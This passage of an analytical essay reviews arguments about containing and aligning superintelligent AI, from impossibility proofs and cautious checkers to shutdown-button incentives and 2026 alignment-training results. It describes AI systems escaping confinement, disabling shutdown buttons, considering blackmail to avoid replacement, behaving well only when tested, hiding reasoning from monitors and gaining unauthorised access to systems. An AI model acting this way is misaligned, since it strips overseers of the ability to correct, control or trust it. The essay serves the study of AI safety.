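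A standard of zero failures can't help with any of these choices, because a 63% risk and a 0.1% risk both fail it. The difference between those risks matters more because the possible loss is so large.

### Whether failure has to be total

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker ignored such differences because they believed a superintelligence is either safe and controlled or it isn't. An ordinary security system, in their view, often fails only partially, perhaps by exposing a small amount of data.

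One entry in their own timeline of AI failures, however, suggests that a safeguard can fail without causing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, if something else intervenes. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, and no war followed.

The same could happen with a confined AI. It might break out of a virtual machine and find itself on a computer with no network connection, or win over one keeper but be reported by another. If the keepers notice and stop nine out of ten breaches before any serious harm, the 1,000 attempts above still carry a 63% chance of a breach, but only about a 10% chance of disaster. The keepers would probably also learn from the first breach, making later ones less likely.

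The best reply is that a superintelligence planning a treacherous turn wouldn't make attempts that people were likely to notice, so the first failure they saw would also be the last. This argument is serious, but it applies to an AI that is patient, far-sighted and good at judging its chances. Less capable systems will presumably come first and make clumsier attempts. Developers can learn from those, though the lessons may not apply to a much more capable successor. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker themselves called the failures of narrow AI a warning.

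They also held people to a lower standard, hoping only to reduce people's dangerous tendencies to a level that society can survive. They expected AI to be "probabilistically safe" at best and treated this as a defeat. But dams and airliners are also only probabilistically safe, and engineers still work hard to make failures less likely.

### The virus that contradicts its detector

The arithmetic shows how hard it is to get close to perfect security, but not that perfect security is impossible. To argue that it is impossible, writers on AI have turned to proofs about what programs can determine about other programs. One of these proofs came from the study of malware.

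Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can tell every virus from every harmless program by examining their code. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and then infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. If it is classified as a virus, it infects nothing and so isn't one, but if it is classified as harmless, it starts infecting. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

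Cohen drew the fairly modest conclusion that for any detector there is a virus that can fool it, although some detector can catch any particular virus. Since perfect detection was impossible, people might accept a detector that raised some false alarms and missed some viruses. His definition of a virus included programs that spread altered copies of themselves, which led to odd results, such as counting a compiler (a program that turns a programmer's text into a working program) as a virus if someone uses it to produce a new version of itself.

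In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) concluded that the only provably safe policy was "isolationism", under which users share nothing. He thought this unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Yampolskiy and his colleagues faced the same choice 25 years later, between isolating an AI and benefiting from its work.

Antivirus software became an industry despite the proof that perfect virus detection is impossible. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that this doesn't make the problem hopeless, but people have to redefine it and look for solutions that work well in practice.

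### From the halting problem to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They started from the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. His argument, like Cohen's, uses a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

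Now imagine a checker that can always decide whether running a program on a given input would harm people. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and build a new program that does two things:

1. It runs *T* on *I*, without affecting the outside world.
2. When *T* has stopped, it does something harmful.

The new program reaches its second step only if *T* stops. Therefore

the new program does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

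Running the checker on the new program would show whether *T* halts on *I*. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every *T* and *I*, so the checker can't exist. Unlike the reduction in the Safe Human Problem, this one runs in the right direction, because it shows that perfect harm detection is at least as hard as the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but Pérez-Acle still listed the conjecture as open in November 2026. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to tell whether the safe will stay shut.

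Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no procedure could solve the containment problem, which they defined as blocking an AI's actions when they would harm people and allowing them otherwise. They added that, because of *Rice's theorem*, nobody could decide in general whether a program was superintelligent. The theorem extends Turing's result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none has. Their practical conclusion was milder than their title. They noted that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they weren't sure the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. At best, they wrote, people would have to accept an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

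### Particular programs and cautious checkers

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group in Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It pointed out that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

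Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They assumed that a superintelligence would need to be able to simulate any program, and that it could receive inputs of any complexity from the world. A single design would then raise every version of the halting problem. CSER answered that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

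Designers may not need that restriction. seL4, the operating-system core that Peterson and colleagues recommended, can run programs that nobody has analysed. Its security proof limits what those programs can reach, so nobody has to predict what they will do. Such a system could run the Goldbach program without anyone knowing whether it would stop, provided the program had no access to the safe. The containment proof works only because its imaginary program can always reach the harmful step.

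An AI that gives advice is harder to isolate, because its answers reach people who can open the safe themselves. The proof doesn't address this difficulty, because it treats harm as a single recognisable operation. Even if the halting problem were solvable, the people running an Oracle AI would still have to define harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues also drew a comparison with *busy beavers*, which has since turned out to favour their critics. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether about forty machines with only five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

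The definition of containment also makes the task harder than security requires, because the checker must allow every harmless program. A checker that rejects every program never lets a dangerous one through. A more useful checker approves the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Linux already treats small programs that extend its kernel this way. Such a checker can err only by rejecting harmless programs, so the unavoidable errors that Alfonseca and colleagues described don't have to include approving a harmful one.

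### What caution costs

Pérez-Acle showed more precisely that, for a rule such as "never open the safe", every cautious checker must reject infinitely many safe programs. This is because no method can verify every safe program, even though watching a program will eventually expose any violation. The Fundamental Theorem of Security has the same asymmetry, since people can see a system fail but can't observe that it will never fail.

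One harmless program that a reliable checker must reject is only slightly longer than the checker itself. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A reliable checker can therefore never approve it, so the program never finds the evidence and never opens the safe.

A time limit makes the check possible, but it can still take a lot of computation. To learn whether a program will open the safe within an hour, a checker can run it in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted, making any early verdict wrong.

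Ordinary programs are rarely this hard to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. A test that ran for only eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But when he wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, only the checker that used its whole time budget judged them correctly, and every faster one was wrong every time.

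The 1.6% has no practical meaning because random programs are a poor guide to the software that people or AI systems write. The impossibility proofs matter most when someone designs a program with the checker in mind, as a capable adversary might, rather than introducing a bug by accident. Even then, a cautious checker would reject the program. The likelier danger is that a company will be tempted to loosen a checker that keeps rejecting useful programs.

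### Finite machines and machines that change

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, proposed avoiding the problem by building only systems that always stop. Many neural networks already do, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers. An input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so in principle someone could test them all. This is impossible in practice even for short inputs, because 300 bits, less than forty characters of ordinary text, have more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

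Melo and colleagues therefore suggested checking each answer as it appears, using a separate program, the judge, to replace any unacceptable answer with a harmless stock reply. This guarantees that every answer passes the judge's check, as long as the judge always finishes running and accepts the stock reply. They acknowledged that the main difficulty is writing the judge. In the example of the scientist with two cures, it would have to identify which drug causes the illness twenty years later.

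In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objected that a guarantee for one finite machine isn't enough if the AI can turn itself into a different one. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures. There is also no procedure that can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive its next change. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because the second would need a supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita concluded that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such systems are narrow rather than general.

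These results again concern every possible system. Engineers could allow an AI to make only those changes that a cautious checker approves, and accept that the checker would also reject many good upgrades. Whether the AI's goals would remain stable is a separate problem. The last step of the argument is also weak, because a language model with frozen weights can still write software, translate poems and explain a blood test. Most people would call such a model fairly general, even though it has stopped changing.

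Other recent papers draw on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic leaves some that the rules can neither prove nor refute. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends the theorem to AI to establish limits on its security and alignment. Vassilev defines an aligned system as one that processes acceptable requests and blocks undesirable ones. This definition also demands exactness in both directions, so a system that blocked too much would fail it without endangering anyone. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines Gödel's theorem with Turing's to argue that sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable. But unpredictable behaviour can still have limits, just as the roll of a standard die is unpredictable but always lands between one and six.

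### The case against control

The broadest of these arguments, Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), appeared in a cybersecurity journal. Yampolskiy reasonably complained that researchers were trying to solve the control problem without first showing that it had a solution. He found no rigorous argument that the problem could or could not be solved, and then tried to prove that complete control is impossible.

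He illustrated four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger wants to use a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it judges that exercise would do them good.

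Yampolskiy argued against explicit control with a paradox. If someone orders an AI to disobey, obeying the order means disobeying and disobeying it means obeying, so he argued that the AI is out of control in either case. The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order a person can put into words. This has little to do with safety, because a car that responds to "Disobey!" with an error message can still have working brakes.

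He objected to delegated control because people who let an AI decide everything are no longer in charge, which is true by definition. He added that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, or it would be of little use. That doesn't follow, since a doctor and a patient can both want the patient to live, and the doctor's advice is still useful because the doctor knows more medicine.

That leaves implicit and aligned control, the kinds people would most like to have. Yampolskiy wrote only that each trades some safety for some control and guarantees neither. Readers noticed the gap when von Wendt and Ellen summarized the paper in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* on LessWrong. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence was a severe problem but objected that the argument dealt with two extremes and did not support the claim that nothing between them could work.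 Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary had picked some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

That survey has its own problems. For example, Yampolskiy relied on a theorem by Conant and Ashby that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argued that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem describes the best possible regulators, not adequate ones. The builder of Armstrong's concrete bunker needs to know what the AI can push against but doesn't need to know what it is thinking. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for a persuasive AI, since its keepers would need some idea of how it might try to influence them.

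Yampolskiy studied only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would cover the easier ones. This is a sensible way to look for a solution, but a proof that the hardest case is impossible to solve would not show that the easier ones are too. Yampolskiy accepted that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. Most of the systems that developers will have to make safe are between that program and his worst case in difficulty.

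The paper is inconsistent about partial success. Yampolskiy wrote that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He later described a compromise in which people give up some of an AI's capability to keep some control over it, and thought such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. According to von Wendt and Ellen's summary, he also concluded that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is much better than doing nothing.

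## Guarding against an AI or shaping what it wants

The barriers in the early papers are designed to hold an AI that is trying to get past them. The main objection is that anyone who has built such an AI has already failed, and should have worked on its goals instead. Researchers call this work *alignment*, which means making an AI's own goals and conduct fit what people want rather than restraining it from outside. The writers who first treated superintelligence as a security problem disagreed about this objection, and some largely accepted it.

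### The non-adversarial principle

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on the wiki where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking about alignment, turns the objection into a design rule that an AGI and its operators should never come into conflict. Engineers who add an off switch should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. If they think the AI isn't ready for the internet, they should look for a design that wouldn't try to do anything there even if it got access.

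The entry treats an AI as something that searches through possible strategies. If an AI behind an air gap is searching for a way out, its keepers are relying on it to find nothing, and they can't be confident of that unless they have thought of every kind of strategy it might consider. Arbital gives two examples of surprising escapes but notes that neither would really be a surprise, since people had already thought of them. If the AI never starts searching for a way out, its keepers don't have to anticipate what it might find.

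Arbital still recommends barriers as a fallback. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but the shell doesn't make a meltdown acceptable. Similarly, developers should keep an unfinished AI off the internet as a precaution. If it tried to escape, they should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

The attitude matters because carelessness about an AI's goals can cancel the protection a barrier gives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI ends up with goals that set it against its developers, and a 20% chance that the barrier fails to hold such an AI. The total risk is 2%. If the developers trust the barrier and become careless about goals, so that the 10% rises to 50%, the total risk rises to 10%, the same as for careful developers with no barrier.

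The principle is harder to apply when developers can't tell whether they have followed it. The argument on Arbital is that everything inside a computer follows from human design and is therefore, in some sense, our choice. This argument fits software that engineers write line by line. Developers of a trained network choose the data and the rewards, but not the individual weights, so they could be responsible for the network's search for escape routes without knowing about it. They might discover the search only when a barrier stopped it, which is a reason to build barriers that also raise an alarm.

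### A shutdown button that the AI accepts

Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem and uses a shutdown button to explain why. The AI has to want the button to exist and want to stop in an orderly way when someone presses it. It must also let the operators decide whether to press it, without trying to influence them either way.

Suppose a robot scores 1 for fetching a cup of coffee and 0 for failing, and would succeed with probability *q* if nobody interfered. Stopping earns it nothing, so it has a reason to disable the button. Its designers therefore add a score of *s* for stopping when someone presses the button. If *s* is less than *q*, the robot does better when nobody presses it, and has a reason to talk people out of it. If *s* is greater than *q*, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. It is indifferent only when

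*s* = *q*,

and *q* changes whenever the robot gets nearer to the coffee or drops the cup. Even if the designers could keep adjusting *s*, an indifferent robot would have no reason to repair a broken button. Arbital adds that a robot with a badly written shutdown clause might stop as ordered but first create a second program to finish the job.

Designers could instead try to build an AI that never thinks about the button. But the button is part of the world, and an AI that looks for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to find out about it.

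The problem comes largely from asking an AI for whatever action gets the highest score. By contrast, a conscientious employee who accepts dismissal hasn't compared the severance pay with the expected wages. Arbital suggests that designers may need more control over which searches an AI starts during other searches, but it offers no method for this.

### Yampolskiy and Fox on cooperation

Yampolskiy and Fox held a similar view in 2012. They thought simple constraints on behaviour were worthless against an AI smart enough to get round them, and described boxing as a stopgap that might be useful until superintelligence arrived. They wrote that a self-improving AI "must want to cooperate", with safe and stable goals from the beginning.

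That sentence is new in their article. In the Thessaloniki paper, which they were expanding, Yampolskiy had set the same grand challenge of keeping a self-improving AI safe, but had not mentioned what the AI would want. Fox may have made the change, since Yampolskiy was much less hopeful when he gave his own view a year later, but this is a guess.

Some early AI safety researchers expected a well-designed AI to help preserve its own goals, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist being reprogrammed. But an AI with bad goals would protect those too, so designers benefit only if they get the goals right before the AI can resist correction.

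Yampolskiy and Fox also wanted each generation of the AI to prove that the next was safe, and they knew of a mathematical obstacle. Suppose an AI will approve a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same rules of proof, the AI would have to show, for every statement *P*, that

if the rules prove *P*, then *P* is true.

By *Löb's theorem*, a set of rules like those of ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these rules prove *P*, then *P* is true" only if it can also prove *P* itself. If the rules could prove this for every statement, they could prove it for 0 = 1, and so they would prove that 0 = 1. An AI with consistent rules of this kind therefore can't prove that everything a successor proves with the same rules will be true. It might be able to prove this about a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove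 less than the last. People trust colleagues without any such proof, and the lack of one doesn't show that the successor would be dangerous.

Yampolskiy and Fox rejected the idea of the AI as a tyrant, except while it was still near human level. At that stage, an AI with bad goals might find it useful to dominate people because it needed their help. A superintelligence would not need their help, and if its goals were to help people get what they value, that would include freedom. On this account, an AI most resembles a scheming adversary near human level, which is also where they thought boxing might work.

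Yampolskiy and Fox quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who predicted that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. They replied that people already depend on modern farming and public health without fearing them. But farming has no goals of its own, and Yampolskiy and Fox accepted that the comparison works only if the AI's goals are right.

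### Muehlhauser's exchange with Yampolskiy

In the 2013 interview for MIRI, Muehlhauser suggested that machine ethics and AI safety engineering complement each other. Constraints might be enough for the limited AIs of the time, but not for a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence, so anyone who built one would have to make sure that it wanted the same things as people. Yampolskiy agreed about the constraints but thought nobody should build fully autonomous machines, because they could never be safe.

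His first reason was that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody could program them into a machine. Making them consistent would mean turning people into something else, which he counted as destroying humanity. Muehlhauser conceded that a superintelligence that reliably served humane values might be impossible. We know general intelligence can exist because humans have it, but we have no comparable evidence that a friendly superintelligence can. He then cited the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. If it is true, a very powerful system that people would be glad to have built should be possible, though it might be very hard to identify.

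Muehlhauser could have gone further, because a machine doesn't need a consistent theory of someone's values to treat them well. A nurse can look after a patient who wants both to quit smoking and to have a cigarette.

Yampolskiy also argued that even if people agreed on a fixed set of values, they could not know that a smarter, self-improving intelligence would keep to them. Muehlhauser accepted that an AI might only seem friendly, or might become unfriendly later. But he thought the real question was whether people could make the risk small enough to justify running the AI, especially if others would soon run AIs with fewer guarantees.

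This test is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a laboratory's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the laboratory waits, there is an 80% chance that a competitor will run an AI with a 30% chance of disaster, so waiting carries a 24% risk. Running the safer AI is better if it prevents the competitor's disaster. If it doesn't, and the two risks are independent, the total is

1 − (0.9 × 0.76) ≈ 32%.

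Every laboratory can make the same argument about its competitors, and each will probably think its own AI is the safer one.

Yampolskiy thought a friendly AI would be harder to build than a general AI, partly because developers couldn't test it in stages, and would therefore probably come later. Muehlhauser didn't respond to this argument. Developers have since tested the behavior of successive models, so testing in stages is possible below superintelligence, though the results may not hold for a superintelligent system.

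Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser disagreed most sharply about whether an AI would discard its good goals. Yampolskiy expected any truly intelligent system to treat friendliness as a bias to remove, just as very smart people treat the constraints society has put in their minds. Muehlhauser answered that what counts as rational depends on one's goals, so an AI that valued human flourishing for its own sake would have no reason to consider that goal irrational. In his view, an AI would stop caring about people only if it valued them as a means to something else and found a better means.

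As a counterexample, Yampolskiy cited people who grow up serving God and later lose their faith. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, said this had happened to him. He attributed it to the way human minds work, which he compared to "spaghetti code", tangled software with no clear structure. A rational agent with a clearly defined final goal would usually keep it. If researchers learned when such agents change their goals, they might be able to prevent those changes.

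Muehlhauser was right about the meaning of "irrational", but his reply mostly applies to AIs whose goals are neatly separated from their reasoning. He admitted that the first powerful AIs might not be like that. Trained networks are closer to spaghetti code in this respect, because they have no obvious place where engineers can read off a final goal. The religious example is also imperfect, though, because people who lose their faith have often decided that God doesn't exist, and an AI is unlikely to decide that people don't exist.

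Yampolskiy's last premise was that bugs, hackers or hardware faults can make any program fail, so no AI can be more than probably safe. But this premise and the one about verification show only that nobody can be certain an autonomous machine is safe, not that every such machine is dangerous. Yampolskiy made both claims in the interview, saying first that autonomous machines "can never be safe" and then that people can't ever *assume* they are.

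Yampolskiy and Spellchecker repeated most of the argument in 2016 but weakened one premise. They wrote that "some truly intelligent system may" discard its friendliness, where the interview had "any truly intelligent system" doing so. The weaker premise is easier to defend, but it leaves open the possibility of building a system that stays friendly.

Muehlhauser asked whether the world could agree never to build autonomous machines. Yampolskiy thought this conceivable but undesirable, because it would mean restricting technology to roughly the level of the Amish or North Korea. He also thought the first AI might be built in a garage, where nobody could stop it. Muehlhauser said this seemed to leave no winning option. Yampolskiy agreed, saying that confinement and safety engineering could delay the problems but that otherwise people would have to be lucky. For example, AGI might prove impossible,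 or growing awareness of the danger might discourage researchers from building it.

The same pessimism appears in the 2016 footnote, which calls an adversarial relationship with a superintelligence regrettable but perhaps unavoidable. It adds that long-term AI safety apparently can't succeed and that even a partial failure would be unacceptable. If shaping an AI's goals is impossible, anyone who builds one is left with containing it as an adversary.

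Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw narrow AI as one way to avoid the choice, because they believed it could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. They defined a narrow system as one that can't switch to a different field without significant redesign. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not sort mail. Developers instead built general-purpose models. But the strongest of these came from companies that spend billions on computing, not from people working in garages, so governments have a better chance of restricting them than Yampolskiy expected.

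### Whether people could wrong an AI by confining it

In his Thessaloniki paper, Yampolskiy asked whether robots should have rights and answered with "a definite 'no'". He argued that machines should be inferior by design and expendable because they can't feel pain. In the previous section, he had called AGI experiments unethical, partly because an AGI might have a consciousness like ours, which made robot suffering "a real possibility".

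These statements contradict each other unless he meant different machines. In a parenthesis he made the less controversial claim that designers can make machines that feel nothing, but then his denial of rights holds only if the designers succeed. Yampolskiy and Fox explicitly denied rights only to machines without the characteristics that make humans moral agents or *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter morally. They recommended building machines without those characteristics, and perhaps without a very human appearance, so that people wouldn't mistakenly credit them with feelings.

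The possibility that an AI can suffer matters for confinement because researchers confine AIs to test them. A useful test may put the AI in a situation that would distress a person, such as learning that it will be replaced, and researchers may repeat the test thousands of times. If the AI can suffer, each repetition adds to the harm. An ethics board might still approve the test to protect people, as boards approve some experiments on animals, but it would have to weigh the harm to the AI.

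Yampolskiy also had a political reason for refusing AIs rights. He thought rights would inevitably lead to voting rights, and that AI voters would soon outnumber human ones because software is easy to copy. This is a good reason not to let AIs vote, but it has little bearing on whether to protect them from cruelty, since many countries protect animals without letting them vote.

The same dispute has returned with real systems. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) denied that AIs have feelings or rights and argued that granting them rights would make containment much harder. It objected to the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which says the company isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient, and predicted that an AI trained on such ideas would act as if it were entitled to freedom. That danger might be a reason to avoid building AIs that can suffer, but it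 isn't evidence that AIs don't suffer. The prediction can be tested. Training on documents about the constitution reduced blackmail in the insider-threat experiments, which counts slightly against the prediction, but the documents covered much more than Claude's moral status.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argued that AI rights and containment are compatible under US law. They thought that even if a future AI were legally a person with a right to go on existing, the law would permit a mandatory off switch that suspends the AI and saves its weights and state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension resembles quarantine, which health officials can already legally impose on a person who has done nothing wrong. But quarantine is temporary, and Yampolskiy thought that people should never release a confined superintelligence.

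Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, took a position closer to that of the Thessaloniki paper. They argued that legal personhood for AI would be unjustified and disastrous, and that present networks are unlikely to be conscious, though they didn't rule out artificial consciousness. Hoel's essay *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, proposes designing AI so that the main theories of consciousness would count it as unconscious. This expands the idea in Yampolskiy's parenthesis into a research programme. Without an agreed test for consciousness, engineers could not be sure that the design had worked.

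An aligned AI shares its keepers' aims, so it isn't a prisoner in the ordinary sense, but aligning it may raise another moral objection. If the AI is conscious, its makers have adjusted its mind until it was content to serve them, which Hoel also considers deeply immoral. In *AI #197*, Zvi objected to a separate proposal to engineer away whatever might make AIs worthy of rights. He expected it to damage alignment and "create an adversarial situation", which the non-adversarial principle is supposed to prevent.

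### What alignment training has achieved

By 2026 researchers could test whether training changes what an AI does in unfamiliar situations. The results from Kutasov and colleagues support the case for shaping goals. The model trained to give advice on users' ethical dilemmas did well in the insider-threat tests and had the best overall score for misconduct in a wider automated audit. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test results but didn't reduce misconduct in audits the researchers had kept separate. That kind of training can leave developers worse off because it hides a problem without fixing it.

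Much of the benefit came from one step in preparing the advice, in which Claude reread the relevant part of its constitution after drafting each answer and rewrote the answer to fit. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests, compared with about 1% with it.

After the advice training, one model that faced replacement considered blackmail and several milder forms of resistance, then decided to accept the company's decision. It reasoned that people should shut down any AI that would blackmail them to avoid being shut down. This is close to the goal described on Arbital, an AI that agrees with having an off switch. However, a model's stated reasons don't always explain its behaviour, and the company was simulated.

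These results weaken Yampolskiy's premise that nobody can put human values into a machine. The constitution is ordinary prose, and it improved the models' behaviour without anyone first making human values consistent. The results are weaker evidence that an AI will keep its values later. The improvements survived a further stage of training by reward, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution already encouraged. A harder test would reward the model for something that conflicts with its values. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

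They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. A model can apparently learn a description of good character without fully adopting it. Yampolskiy's doubts about verification hold up well, since Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their audits could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

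Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which showed that the best methods can carry over, not that alignment training usually does. Lindsey also had to explain real misconduct by AI models, including attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

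Developers now combine alignment training with safeguards that assume the training may have failed. Lindsey worries that one of these safeguards, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect the network's internal activity directly. Such tools would help with both training and safeguards, because developers could use them to check what training had done to a model and to catch it misbehaving.

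OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so they have to rely on samples. One worry is that models behave well only because they recognise a test, and would behave worse in real use. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested did the opposite, respecting warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This is good evidence that such tests can help developers choose between current models. The evidence doesn't cover a treacherous turn, because an AI planning one would behave well in ordinary use too.
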